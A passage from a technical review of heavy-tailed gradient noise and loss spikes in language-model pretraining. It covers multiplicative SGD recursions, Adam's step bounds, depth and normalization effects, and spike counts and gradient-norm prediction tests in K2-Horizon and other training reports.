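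A batch containing the rare token is also extreme only compared with that row's usual gradient. A common token may occur 10,000 times in a batch, and if its prediction errors are around 0.5 and unrelated, their sum is about 50 on the same scale, so the rare token barely changes the length of the whole gradient. The rare token matters mainly to an optimizer such as Adam, which compares each weight's gradient with its own past gradients. Some researchers see this imbalance in word frequency as a reason for Adam's advantage.

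Vocabulary size also limits how rare a token can be. If the 250,624 tokens of the K2 models followed Zipf's law exactly, the rarest would make up one token in 3.3 million and would appear about ten times in each batch of the largest model. But real vocabularies include some much rarer tokens, and rare words cluster in a few documents. Unusual combinations of common tokens have no comparable lower limit on frequency, so they are a more plausible source of isolated outliers in large batches than rare tokens are.

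### Adding "bad" tokens to a batch

Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms*, examined the effect of badly predicted tokens in a pretrained GPT-2 Small. They chose tokens by the probability the model gave them, with a level of 0.95 for "good" tokens and one in ten million for "bad" ones. They started with batches of only good tokens, replaced one token and then four with bad ones, and computed the singular values of the gradient matrices each time. Their batch sizes included 4, 16 and 64.

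The bad tokens markedly raised the largest singular values and left most of the others nearly unchanged. Yukhimchuk and colleagues plot the increase but give no figures for it. They show plots only for the first feed-forward matrix in layer 5 but report similar trends in every layer. They use the result to motivate clipping singular values.

The formula above gives rough gradient sizes for the output matrix. A token with probability 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and its vector p − y has a length between 0.05 and 0.07. A token with probability one in ten million has a loss of 16.1 and a length between 1 and √2, so its gradient is 14 to 28 times larger if h has the same length for both. One such token would dominate a batch of 16 if the other 15 had probability 0.95 and gradients pointing in unrelated directions, because those 15 gradients would add up to at most about 0.27 times the length of h.

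Extreme gradients are concentrated in a few singular values because one position's gradient for the output matrix has only one non-zero singular value. Adding such a matrix to another can raise the top singular value by any amount, but the new second singular value cannot exceed the old first one. Four bad tokens can therefore lift at most four singular values above the old maximum. The limit is looser in layer 5, because attention makes the loss at one position depend on activations at many earlier positions.

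The experiment is good evidence that a surprising token can create a dominant direction in the gradient. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in pretraining. A batch made up entirely of tokens predicted with 95% confidence produces unusually small gradients, so one surprising token stands out more than it would in ordinary text. Real batches also contain many thousands or millions of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so if its probabilities were accurate, tokens this improbable (at most one in ten million) would appear at no more than about one position in 200. A large batch could contain anywhere from almost none to many of them.

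The selection also measures surprise rather than rarity, so common words in unlikely places count as bad and rare names that the context makes obvious count as good. Testing the explanation based on Zipf's law would require freezing the weights and comparing the noise from rare and common tokens that the model predicts equally badly.

### How repeated multiplication creates a power law

Heavy tails can also arise when neither the data nor the noise in a single step has them. Suppose a number x changes at every step by the rule

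```
x → a·x + b
```

with fresh random values of a and b each time. Let a be 0.4 or 1.4 with equal chance. One step of each kind multiplies x by 0.56, so x usually shrinks, and b keeps it from settling at zero. But ten growth steps in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024 and multiply x by 29. Longer runs are rarer and make x larger still.

The resulting tail index follows from a short argument. Assume that in the long run P(|x| > t) ≈ C·t^(−α) for large t. When x is very large, b hardly matters, and the next value exceeds t if |x| exceeds t/|a|. The chance of this is

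```
E[ C · (t/|a|)^(−α) ] = C · t^(−α) · E|a|^α
```

In the long run the distribution stays the same from one step to the next, so the last factor must equal 1 and the tail index α solves E|a|^α = 1. In the example, the average of |a| is 0.9 and the average of a² is 1.06, so α lies between 1 and 2. It is about 1.74, so x has infinite variance even if b is Gaussian.

Harry Kesten proved the general theorem in 1973, and Charles Goldie later extended it. The theorem requires the average of log|a| to be negative, so that x does not diverge, and the tails of b to be no heavier than those the multiplication produces. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) also describes the opposite case, in which b has a power-law tail with a smaller index than the multiplication alone would produce. The tail of x then has the same index as the tail of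 b.

### SGD near a minimum

The one-weight regression described earlier shows why SGD follows this rule. Write u for the input and x for the distance θ − θ* from the best weight, and add a random error e to each target. The gradient of one example is then u²x − ue, so one step of SGD with learning rate η gives

```
x → (1 − η · mean of u²) · x  +  η · mean of (u·e)
```

where the means run over the mini-batch. The bracket is a and the last term is b. The size of a exceeds 1 when η times the mean of u² is greater than 2. The step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

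Suppose u² is 0.6 or 2.4 with equal probability. At a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of 1, a is either 0.4 or −1.4. The formula uses only the absolute value of a, so α is again 1.74.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Possible values of a | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.4, −1.4 | 1.74 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.4, −0.5, −1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.46, −1.16 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52, −0.92 | no power-law tail |

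Doubling the batch or cutting the learning rate by 10% makes the variance finite. At 0.8, no example makes the step overshoot that far, and the power law disappears. With Gaussian inputs, the power law never disappears completely, because u² occasionally exceeds any limit, but α can become so large that the tail doesn't matter in practice.

The same form appears near a minimum of a more complicated loss if each example's gradient is roughly linear there. The number a becomes the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) averaged over the examples in the mini-batch. The tail index then depends on how fast long products of such random matrices grow.

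Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, worked this out for linear regression in d dimensions, with fresh Gaussian inputs of variance σ² in every direction. They proved that α rises with the batch size and falls with the learning rate, the variance σ² and the dimension, with some of these results limited to α of at least 1. The variance of the weights becomes infinite at the learning rate

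```
η_crit = 2B / ( σ² · (d + B + 1) )
```

For one weight, this follows from setting the average of a² to 1. When d is much larger than B, the critical rate is nearly proportional to B, so the ratio η/B largely determines the tail.

Infinite variance without divergence requires a learning rate above η_crit but below the rate at which the weights diverge. With one weight, σ = 1 and a batch size of 1, that range runs from 0.67 to about 2.4. With 100 weights, it starts at 0.0196 and ends only about 0.1% higher. The range narrows because Gaussian inputs in many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so every step scales the weights by nearly the same factor. Real data vary mostly along a few directions, so the range is probably wider for them.

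Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues ran simulations with 100 weights, learning rates from 0.02 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 1 to 20, repeating each run 1,600 times. The estimated α fell as η/B rose, as the theory predicts, and in some settings it dropped below 1. But with a batch size of 1, all of these learning rates are above the stable range, so the lowest estimates probably come from runs that were diverging.

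They also found that α fell as η/B rose in fully connected image classifiers and in most of the middle layers of a convolutional network. These estimates treat all the weights in a layer as draws from one stable distribution, so they have the same pooling problem. The batches held only 1 to 10 images.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney simulated the one-weight case for 10 million steps with Gaussian data, a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The theory predicts α = 2.90, and they measured 2.95 ± 0.06, but a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal tail. The theory was much less informative for a regression on wine-quality data with 12 attributes. Their theorem guaranteed only that α was at most 22, and they estimated it at about 0.45.

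They also proved a more general result for nonlinear problems. If an optimizer's update brings points closer together on average but sometimes stretches all large distances, the tail of the weight distribution lies between two power laws. Later work sharpened the theory for simple models. *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Damek and Mentemeier, 2024) settled several open questions about linear regression. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) gives explicit upper and lower bounds on α for a continuous-time version of SGD.

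These theorems concern the weights in the long run at a constant learning rate. They do not imply that the gradient noise is heavy-tailed at fixed weights. In the one-weight example with Gaussian data, the noise at any given x has finite moments of every order, and it looks heavy-tailed only when pooled over many steps. The heavy-tailed histograms from nanoGPT came from an untrained network with frozen weights, so this mechanism cannot explain them. Hodgkinson and Mahoney suggest that the noise at fixed weights might instead be log-normal.

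### Does the theory extend to Adam?

Language-model training departs from these assumptions because Adam rescales every gradient and the learning rate changes during the run, usually falling towards the end.

Under SGD, a weight twice as far from the minimum moves about twice as far in one step, so repeated overshooting can grow without limit. The theory depends mainly on this proportionality, which Adam removes by dividing by the size of recent gradients. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that, once the early bias corrections have faded, no weight can move by more than about 1.17η in one step, however large its gradient. The multiplier a is therefore practically 1 for very large x.

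AdamW limits the weights even more tightly. It multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient, and then adds a change of at most 1.17η. In the long run no weight can exceed 1.17/λ in size, or about 12 at the common setting λ = 0.1, so the weights cannot have a power-law tail. This bound also holds for a falling learning rate, as long as the rates add up to enough for the starting weights to fade.

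The simulations are consistent with this. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, which divides by the same kind of running average as Adam but has no momentum in its basic form, most estimates of α were close to 2, the value for Gaussian fluctuations. They left adaptive methods and changing learning rates to future work. Hodgkinson and Mahoney wrote Adam with fixed settings as a random recursion, but noted that its geometric decay can prevent heavy-tailed fluctuations.

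Adam could still produce short bursts. Its second-moment estimate v lags behind the gradients, and until it catches up, Adam behaves somewhat like SGD with a fixed step size for each weight. Overshooting could then compound for several steps before v grows enough to shrink the updates. A theory of such bursts would have to track the weights, the momentum and v together, and give the probability of a burst of a given size within a limited number of steps. It could not rely on a long-run distribution, because a falling learning rate keeps changing that distribution.

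No published result appears to do this. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the long-run mean and covariance of RMSProp on a quadratic loss, but it assumes Gaussian noise. *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026) allows the learning rate to fall with the number of steps n, at a rate roughly between 1/√n and 1/n, but it describes the typical fluctuations of an average over many steps, not the chance of an extreme step.

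Other recent theory assumes heavy-tailed noise without explaining its source. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) and *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kim and Fan, 2026) both study how well Adam converges under the usual assumption of a finite p-th moment.

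## Do depth and scale make extreme gradients worse?

Rare text and repeated updates can both produce extreme gradients in a network of any depth. Song and colleagues rely on a further claim, that the layers themselves amplify the extremes, so deeper models have heavier tails. Their abstract names "multiple layer composition" as one reason heavy-tailed noise survives averaging over a mini-batch.

### How variation compounds across layers

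A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of N layers. Write x₁ for the input of the first layer, x₂ for its output, and so on. The Jacobian Jₙ of layer n is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the bottom of the stack is

```
∂L/∂x_1 = ∂L/∂x_(N+1) · J_N · J_(N−1) · … · J_1
```

The gradients of the weights depend on this error signal, so anything the Jacobians do to it affects them too.

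As a toy model, suppose each layer multiplies the length of the error signal by a random factor that varies between training examples. The factors are independent and log-normal with a median of 1, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.90 and 1.11. Logarithms of factors add, so after N layers the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.1·√N. The 99.9th percentile of a Gaussian is 3.09 standard deviations above its median, so the 99.9th percentile of the product is e^(0.309·√N).

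| Layers | 99.9th percentile ÷ median | Tail index fitted at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 48 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 96 | 21 | 3.4 |

In the toy model, depth makes extreme values worse. But a log-normal variable has finite variance at every depth, so composing layers does not by itself produce noise that mini-batch averaging can't reduce. After 96 layers, the standard deviation of the product is about 1.3 times its mean, and the average over 1,024 examples fluctuates by only about 4%.

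The gradient can also grow with depth without becoming heavier-tailed. If every layer multiplied the error signal of every example by 1.05, the gradient would be 108 times larger after 96 layers, but the ratio between an extreme example and a typical one would not change. Adam would cancel this constant factor. Only variation between examples, or between steps, makes the tail heavier. Frequent instability does not imply a heavier tail either, since a model can also become unstable because its learning rate is too high.

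### What residual connections and normalization change

Each transformer layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network. A residual connection adds each sub-layer's input to its output, so the Jacobian of the sum with respect to that input is the identity matrix plus the sub-layer's own Jacobian.

This greatly weakens the compounding. Suppose the factor at each layer is 1 + 0.1u, where u varies the way the whole factor did before. Most of the factor is then the same for every example, and after 96 layers the 99.9th percentile is about 1.3 times the median instead of 21 times.

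The toy model also assumes that the layers vary independently, which can understate the problem. If the same examples had the largest factors at every layer, the logarithms of those factors would add without partly cancelling. The 99.9th percentile would then be 41 times the median after 12 layers without residual connections, and 22 times after 96 layers with them.

Some correlation is likely because of layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a sub-layer. This prevents large activations from growing from layer to layer, but in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the vector's entries. A token with an unusually short vector therefore gets an amplified gradient. The shortcut carries much of that vector to the next layer, where it may still be short.

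### Small embeddings and the bound on the gradient

In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to keep this product of Jacobians small. They had noticed that loss spikes tended to occur when the gradient norm suddenly grew, and assumed that the growth caused the spikes.

They bounded the top singular value of each sub-layer's Jacobian. The shortcut contributes 1. The sub-layer contributes at most the product of the top singular values of its parts, and a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ has a top singular value of about σ(√rows + √columns). If the activation function is replaced by the identity, this gives

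```
feed-forward:  1 + σ_1 · σ_2 · (√d + √d_ffn)² / σ_x
attention:     1 + σ_O · 2√d · ‖J_Z‖ / σ_x
```

Here d is the width of the model, d_ffn the inner width of the feed-forward network, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ_O the standard deviations of the weights. J_Z is the Jacobian of the attention heads, and σ_x is the standard deviation of the vector on the shortcut. To keep the bounds small, the sub-layers must start with small weights and the shortcut must carry a large vector.

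The usual initialization meets only the first condition. It draws all weights with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), then divides the last matrix of each sub-layer by √(2N). With d_ffn = 4d, the numerator of the feed-forward bound becomes 3.6/√(2N), which does not depend on width. But the embeddings, which represent the tokens at the bottom of the stack, also have a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), so the vector on the shortcut gets smaller as the model gets wider. Multiplying the embeddings by √d removes this effect.

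For the three model sizes of Takase and colleagues, the formula gives the following bounds for the first feed-forward sub-layer, assuming the shortcut there is still about as large as the embeddings.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Bound, usual embeddings | Bound, scaled embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 24 | 2,304 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 47 | 1.6 |

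They trained these models on C4. The two smaller models spiked with the usual embeddings, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model spiked more often. Neither spiked when they scaled the embeddings or applied layer normalization to them. Either method also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on WikiText from 22.6 to 21.3 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

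At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and its gradient became too large for training to continue. The model with scaled embeddings finished with a perplexity of 14.5. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both models finished with almost the same perplexity (15.1 and 15.3), so scaling the embeddings mainly allowed a higher learning rate.

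This is good evidence that an initialization detail can make larger models less stable, but it is not evidence about depth. The 350-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers, so the increase in spikes between them came with greater width. The 13-billion-parameter model is deeper, but it was also trained with a larger batch size, a different β2 and lower learning rates.

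The bound is also very loose. With a shortcut of standard deviation 1, the feed-forward bound for 24 layers allows the gradient to grow by a factor of 1.52 per layer, or about 23,000 over the whole stack. To grow that much, the error signal would have to point in the most stretched direction at every layer. A random error signal would grow by only about 17% over all 24 layers, because each layer adds a small, nearly perpendicular vector to it. This total barely changes with depth, since the initialization shrinks each sub-layer as the number of layers increases.

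Takase and colleagues did not measure how the gradient varied from batch to batch, so their results don't show whether the tail became heavier. They also tested a method that cuts the gradient of the embeddings to a tenth without changing the shortcut, and it did not prevent spikes. If Adam largely cancels constant factors, this result is unsurprising. Short vectors on the shortcut may instead do harm because a small change in the weights can change their length by a large proportion, which changes the gradient by a large proportion too.

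Another of their experiments is compatible with gradient noise as a cause of spikes. With the number of tokens per update fixed, the loss of a 350-million-parameter model spiked with sequences of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens but not with shorter ones. They attribute this to the effect of sequence length on the size of the attention output, which the shortcut accumulates. But a batch of shorter sequences also draws on more documents, so its gradient should be less noisy.

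### Uneven stretching within a layer

*DNT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces heavy-tailed gradients to Jacobians that stretch different directions unevenly. If every layer scaled one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, the ratio between them would grow from 1.5 after one layer to about 130 after 12.

Their explanation accounts for large differences between the entries of one gradient, which is what they mean by "heavy-tailed", but not directly for outliers in the noise of a single weight. A fixed Jacobian applied to a Gaussian error signal gives another Gaussian, with more variance in some directions than in others. Pooling the entries would make this Gaussian look heavy-tailed, as pooling can in tail-index estimates from image networks. Heavier-tailed noise in a single weight requires a Jacobian that changes from example to example.

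Qi and colleagues redesigned the transformer so that the size of the weights and activations has less effect on the Jacobians. Their Deeply Normalized Transformer, or DNT, normalizes vectors at four points:

- after the embedding, which fixes the size of the vector that enters the shortcut
- before attention, which keeps the size of the layer's input from affecting attention
- after each sub-layer but before the addition to the shortcut, so that doubling the sub-layer's weights no longer doubles its contribution to the Jacobian
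- on the queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention logits

The normalization after the embedding is the same remedy that worked for Takase and colleagues, and is used for a similar reason. Very small embedding vectors can make gradients explode, and very large ones can make them vanish.

The direct evidence that DNT has lighter tails is limited to histograms of gradient entries in vision transformers. In the standard model, the absolute values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.0001, while in DNT most were below about 0.00001. Dividing every entry by ten would cause the same shift without changing the shape of the distribution. The histograms therefore show that DNT has smaller gradients, but comparing the tails would require dividing each model's gradients by their typical size.

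The indirect evidence comes from training. SGD with momentum usually does worse than Adam on transformers, and Qi and colleagues attribute this to heavy-tailed gradients. They trained both GPT-2 models and their own models on web text for 200,000 steps and reported the following validation losses.

| Model and optimizer | 124M, 12 layers | 774M, 36 layers | 1.4B, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AdamW | 2.867 | 2.492 | 2.435 |
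| GPT-2, momentum SGD | 2.906 | 2.544 | 2.472 |
| DNT, AdamW | 2.863 | 2.481 | 2.396 |
| DNT, momentum SGD | 2.849 | 2.503 | 2.408 |

The redesign helped momentum SGD at every size, and in the smallest model SGD did slightly better than AdamW. But the gap between the optimizers in GPT-2 did not consistently widen with depth, as it should if depth made the tails heavier and heavier tails hurt SGD. The gap was 0.039 at 12 layers, 0.052 at 36 and 0.037 at 48. It did widen in image classifiers, from 3.5 percentage points of accuracy at 24 layers to 7.3 at 32, although the learning rate and weight decay for SGD differed between those two models.

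All these comparisons depend on tuning, which was only rough for SGD. The language runs also capped the norm of the whole gradient at 1.0, which limits the effect of an extreme gradient under SGD. The results therefore show that a better-normalized transformer needs Adam less, but they don't establish that lighter tails are the reason.

### Opposing groups of examples

Depth could also affect extreme gradients through the training data. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) studies small groups of examples that share a strong feature but require opposite predictions. For example, a colon in text is sometimes followed by a new line and sometimes by the word "the". If the model raises the probability of a new line after every colon, its loss falls on the examples with a new line and rises on those with "the".

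They found such groups by tracking the loss of every training example, picking out those whose loss had just risen or fallen the most, and sorting them by eye. Most of their experiments used image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, by growing amounts, until the overall loss spiked. They found the same behaviour in a GPT-2 model trained on web text. Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so noise cannot have caused the spikes in the full-batch experiments.

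To explain why depth matters, they analyzed a linear network with two layers. Let x be the ordinary features, w the weights that would predict the target from them, and x_o a rare, strong feature whose sign is useless for prediction. The network and its loss are

```
prediction = c · (b·x + b_o·x_o)
loss       = ½·‖c·b − w‖² + ½·q·(c²·‖b_o‖² + 1)
```

where c is the second layer, b and b_o are the weights of the first layer, and q measures the strength of the rare feature. The best solution has b_o = 0 and c·b = w. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes b_o by the rule

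```
b_o → (1 − η·q·c²) · b_o
```

With q = 100 and η = 0.01, the bracket is zero at the start, when c = 1, and the network drops the rare feature immediately. But to fit a large w, the network must increase c as well as b. Once c² reaches 2.5, the bracket is −1.5, so any remaining b_o changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at every step. The network becomes more sensitive to the rare feature because the second layer amplifies both features together. Without the second layer, c would stay at 1 and b_o would not grow.

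The swings can end on their own because a large b_o also creates a gradient that pushes c back down. Rosenfeld and Risteski proved that the curvature of the loss, which is q·c² in this rule, rises during training to at least (5/8)·‖w‖·q, and they simulated the swings that follow.

Their proof covers two layers, and they cite earlier theory for the claim that the effect strengthens with depth. The same algebra gives a rough idea of how much it strengthens. In a chain of D linear layers that contribute equally, the curvature for the rare feature at the solution is q·‖w‖^(2(D−1)/D). If ‖w‖ is 10, the curvature is 10q for two layers, 68q for 12 and 95q for 96. In this model, the influence of opposing groups grows with depth but levels off quickly.

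Opposing groups can also produce heavy-tailed noise when training uses mini-batches. Suppose one example in 1,000 has a gradient of +1,000 for some weight, one in 1,000 has −1,000, and the rest have +1 or −1 at random. The full gradient is zero. A batch of 100 contains no outlier about 82% of the time, and its average gradient is then around 0.1 in size. With one outlier, the average is about 10 in size. In this example, depth would make the tail heavier by increasing the gradients of the rare examples more than those of the others.

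### Measurements at different depths and sizes

In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained simplified transformers with 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers to solve small regression problems with Gaussian inputs. They changed only the depth and compared the distributions of the gradient noise itself, rather than a bound or the training loss. The noise was more heavy-tailed with 6 or 8 layers than with 2 or 4.

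But their networks probably exaggerate the effect. They have no normalization, no feed-forward sub-layers and no softmax in the attention. Each layer multiplies its input by itself twice, so its output contains third powers of the input. Two layers produce ninth powers, and eight produce powers up to 6,561. High powers of a Gaussian variable are extremely heavy-tailed in the loose sense, although all their moments are finite. In a real transformer, normalization and softmax largely prevent this.

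Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index α for image classifiers of many sizes and found that the effect of size depended on the dataset and the architecture. In fully connected networks, α fell on MNIST as the networks grew, especially in depth, but on CIFAR-10 size had no clear effect. In convolutional networks, α rose with width and then levelled off, so the smallest networks had the heaviest tails.

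The trend is small even on MNIST, where all the estimates for fully connected networks lie between 1.1 and 1.2. The estimator pools all the weights, so adding layers could also lower the estimate without creating any outliers if the typical gradient size differs more between layers in a deeper network. In separate estimates of α for each layer, the later layers had the heavier tails. If the product of Jacobians were the cause, the earlier layers should have had the heavier tails, because the gradients of the first layers pass through the most Jacobians.

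For language models, Song and colleagues support the claim about depth and scale by citing Wortsman and colleagues on instabilities such as logit growth, and Huang and colleagues on gradient spikes. Logit growth is not evidence about the shape of the noise distribution. Gradient spikes are more relevant, but they can become larger or more frequent just because the scale of the gradient changes during training. Song and colleagues measured the noise at only one model size, so their measurements cannot show a trend with size.

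Larger models can also have more gradient spikes in individual entries simply because they have more weights. Suppose each weight has a one in a trillion chance per step of receiving a gradient above some extreme multiple of its typical size. A model with 124 million weights would have such an entry about once in 8,000 steps, and a model with 375 billion weights would have one about every third step, even though the tail for each weight is the same. A single entry also matters less in the larger model, so a higher count of extreme entries need not mean more loss spikes.

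## How often do large training runs spike, and does the gradient give warning?

More extreme gradients matter for training only if they cause loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* has the most detailed record of both. The K2 team counted the loss spikes in all six of its pretraining runs, including those in stretches of training it later discarded, and tested whether the gradient norm predicts spikes in the largest run.

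### Spike counts in K2-Horizon

The detector described earlier scores each step by how far the loss y lies above its rolling median m:

```
z = (y − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)
```

The denominator of z is the rescaled median absolute deviation (MAD), and a spike starts when z exceeds 5. If the fluctuations were Gaussian, z would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, so the largest model's 450,000 steps should contain no spikes by chance.

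They contain 154 spikes, or about one every 2,900 steps, on the chain of steps that led to the finished model. Another 222 occurred on branches that the team erased by going back to a checkpoint. The largest model trained in two phases with different data, and the second phase started with a fresh optimizer state.

| Model | Layers | Peak learning rate | Accepted spikes | Per 100,000 steps | Erased spikes | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run |
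|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 0.0008 | 65 | 11 | 2 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 36 | 0.0004 | 225 | 20 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 36 | 0.0003 | 403 | 37 | 106 | 43% |
| 32B | 64 | 0.00015 | 100 | 9 | 5 | 52% |
| 36B | 48 | 0.0004 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 61 | 0.00014 | 83 | 40 | 184 | 49% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 61 | 0.00014 | 71 | 30 | 38 | 62% |

The number of spikes does not rise steadily with size or depth. The 32B model is the deepest, but it spiked a quarter as often as the 7B model. Excluding the 7B model, the lowest and highest rates are those of the 36B and 375B models, which are mixtures of experts. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks (the experts). The models also differ in learning rate and normalization, so the table does not show the effect of scale alone.

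In each of two pairs of models, both models trained on the same batches at every step. In the first pair, the 7B model had 403 accepted spikes and the 32B model had 100. In the second pair, which also shared a peak learning rate, the 3.7B model had 225 and the 36B model had 30. The same text therefore leads to very different numbers of spikes in different models. It would be useful to check whether paired models spiked at the same steps, which the public training logs should allow.

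The erased spikes are harder to interpret because spikes are counted again each time the run replays the same steps. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Five of the next six attempts to reach step 199,538 spiked within four steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. A few such places could account for a large part of the 184 erased spikes in phase 1.

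A run restarted from an earlier checkpoint passed step 199,538 without spiking. If the replays drew the same batches, as is usual, the text alone did not cause the spike at that step, and the weights and optimizer state saved at step 199,500 must already have been vulnerable.

### Height, duration and timing

Most of the accepted spikes were short, and half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The median peak had a z of about 17, and the largest had a z of about 950. In one example from phase 1, a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89 gave a z of about 15, so one unit of z corresponded to roughly 0.012 in loss. At that rate, the threshold of 5 is a rise of 0.06 in loss, and the median peak is a rise of 0.2. The largest peak would be a rise of about 11, which would make the model roughly as bad as one that gives every token equal probability.

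The heights are clearly heavy-tailed in the loose sense. If their distribution fell off exponentially above the threshold with the same median, the largest of 83 would be around 90. These figures leave out the worst events because they cover only the accepted trajectory. The jump to a loss of 18 was on an erased branch, as was an excursion that kept the loss above 2 for 151 steps.

Heavy-tailed spike heights are not evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise, because an instability can produce them without an extreme gradient to start it. Suppose an instability doubles the excess loss at every step and has an even chance of ending at each one. The excess then grows by a factor of 2^k with probability 2^(−k), which is a power law with a tail index of 1. The height of a spike may depend mainly on how long the instability lasts.

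A very short spike may not involve an instability. The training loss at each step comes from a new batch, so an unusually difficult batch raises it for one step without damaging the weights. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of text just before and after the spike would distinguish the two cases.

Spikes also continued late into training. In the 7B and 3.7B models, close to 40% of spikes came in the first 40% of the run, as would be expected if they were spread evenly. In the 0.9B model, 91% did. This was the only model whose learning rate fell during pretraining, while the other models' rates stayed at their peak. The K2 team suspects that this explains the difference. Its previous model, the 70-billion-parameter *K2-V2* (2025), also had a falling learning rate, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training.

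The largest model spiked less in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data and a lower learning rate. It had 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, and ten of them barely crossed the threshold. This fits the learning-rate explanation, although the data changed too. It does not show whether gradient noise is the cause, because a lower learning rate reduces the damage from an extreme gradient and also makes other instabilities less likely.

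### Does the gradient norm predict a spike?

The K2 team tested whether the gradient norm gives warning of a spike by modelling the probability that one begins at a given step of the largest run, using the gradient norm over the preceding steps. The model also controlled for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes. Spikes cluster, so without these controls a gradient norm that was still high after one spike could look like a warning of the next.

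The gradient norm clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it. For each standard deviation by which the log gradient norm rose over those steps, a spike's odds went up 1.9-fold in the first phase and 1.8-fold in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction.

This is too weak for a useful alarm. In phase 1, an accepted spike began about once every 2,500 steps. If the factor of 1.9 also holds at higher gradient norms, a norm two standard deviations above normal raises the risk to about 1 in 700 per step, so nearly every alarm would be false. The K2 team adds that the norm rises so close to the spike that the rise may already be part of it.

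The result does not rule out extreme gradients as a cause. The loss at each step is measured before the weights change, so an extreme gradient can raise the loss no earlier than the next step. It could therefore appear just one step before the spike, inside the ten-step window. If the elevation is an average of logarithms over the window, a tenfold jump at a single step would count as a rise of only 26%. A norm over all the weights can also hide a huge jump in one entry. A better test would measure the gradient at each of the last few steps separately, and in individual matrices or entries.

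Most large gradients do not lead to a loss spike. The K2 team capped the gradient norm at 1.0, and the cap took effect on about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1, or more than 3,000 steps. There were 267 spikes on all branches, although a long spike can include many capped steps.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) reports on a small, fully logged run that gives a cleaner example. The same cap took effect on 0.16% of steps after the warm-up, always for a single step with immediate recovery. Only two batches in about 81,000 steps produced a gradient norm above 5, which triggered a rule that skipped five updates. The developers think unusual batches, such as ones with few distinct tokens, explain the large gradients better than instability does. The cap and the skipped updates may have helped keep these gradients harmless.

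The way documents are packed into batches can also create extreme gradient norms. In a small experiment in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the usual method let long documents fill several places in one batch. Drawing pieces from a large pool of documents instead cut the kurtosis of the gradient norm from 187 to 14.6. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, and it is 3 for a Gaussian. Some outliers in the norm therefore reflect the choice of documents in a batch, and earlier norms can hardly predict that choice.

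The loss itself may give more warning than the gradient norm, at least in small models. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) studied small transformers learning modular addition (addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock). One rule gave a warning when the logarithm of the loss fluctuated little from step to step relative to its overall variation. With a threshold chosen on other runs to limit false alarms, the rule warned of every spike in the test runs in advance. Such small fluctuations suggest a steady drift before the spike rather than a sudden shock. There is little reason to expect the same success in language-model pretraining, where each batch contains new text that makes the loss fluctuate more.

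### What other developers report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in the training of two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks restored the runs temporarily, but the spikes returned. The report does not give the number of spikes. The developers consistently traced them to outliers in the expert layers, and the choice of experts seemed to make these outliers worse. The outliers were extreme values inside the network, so they do not show that the gradient noise was extreme.

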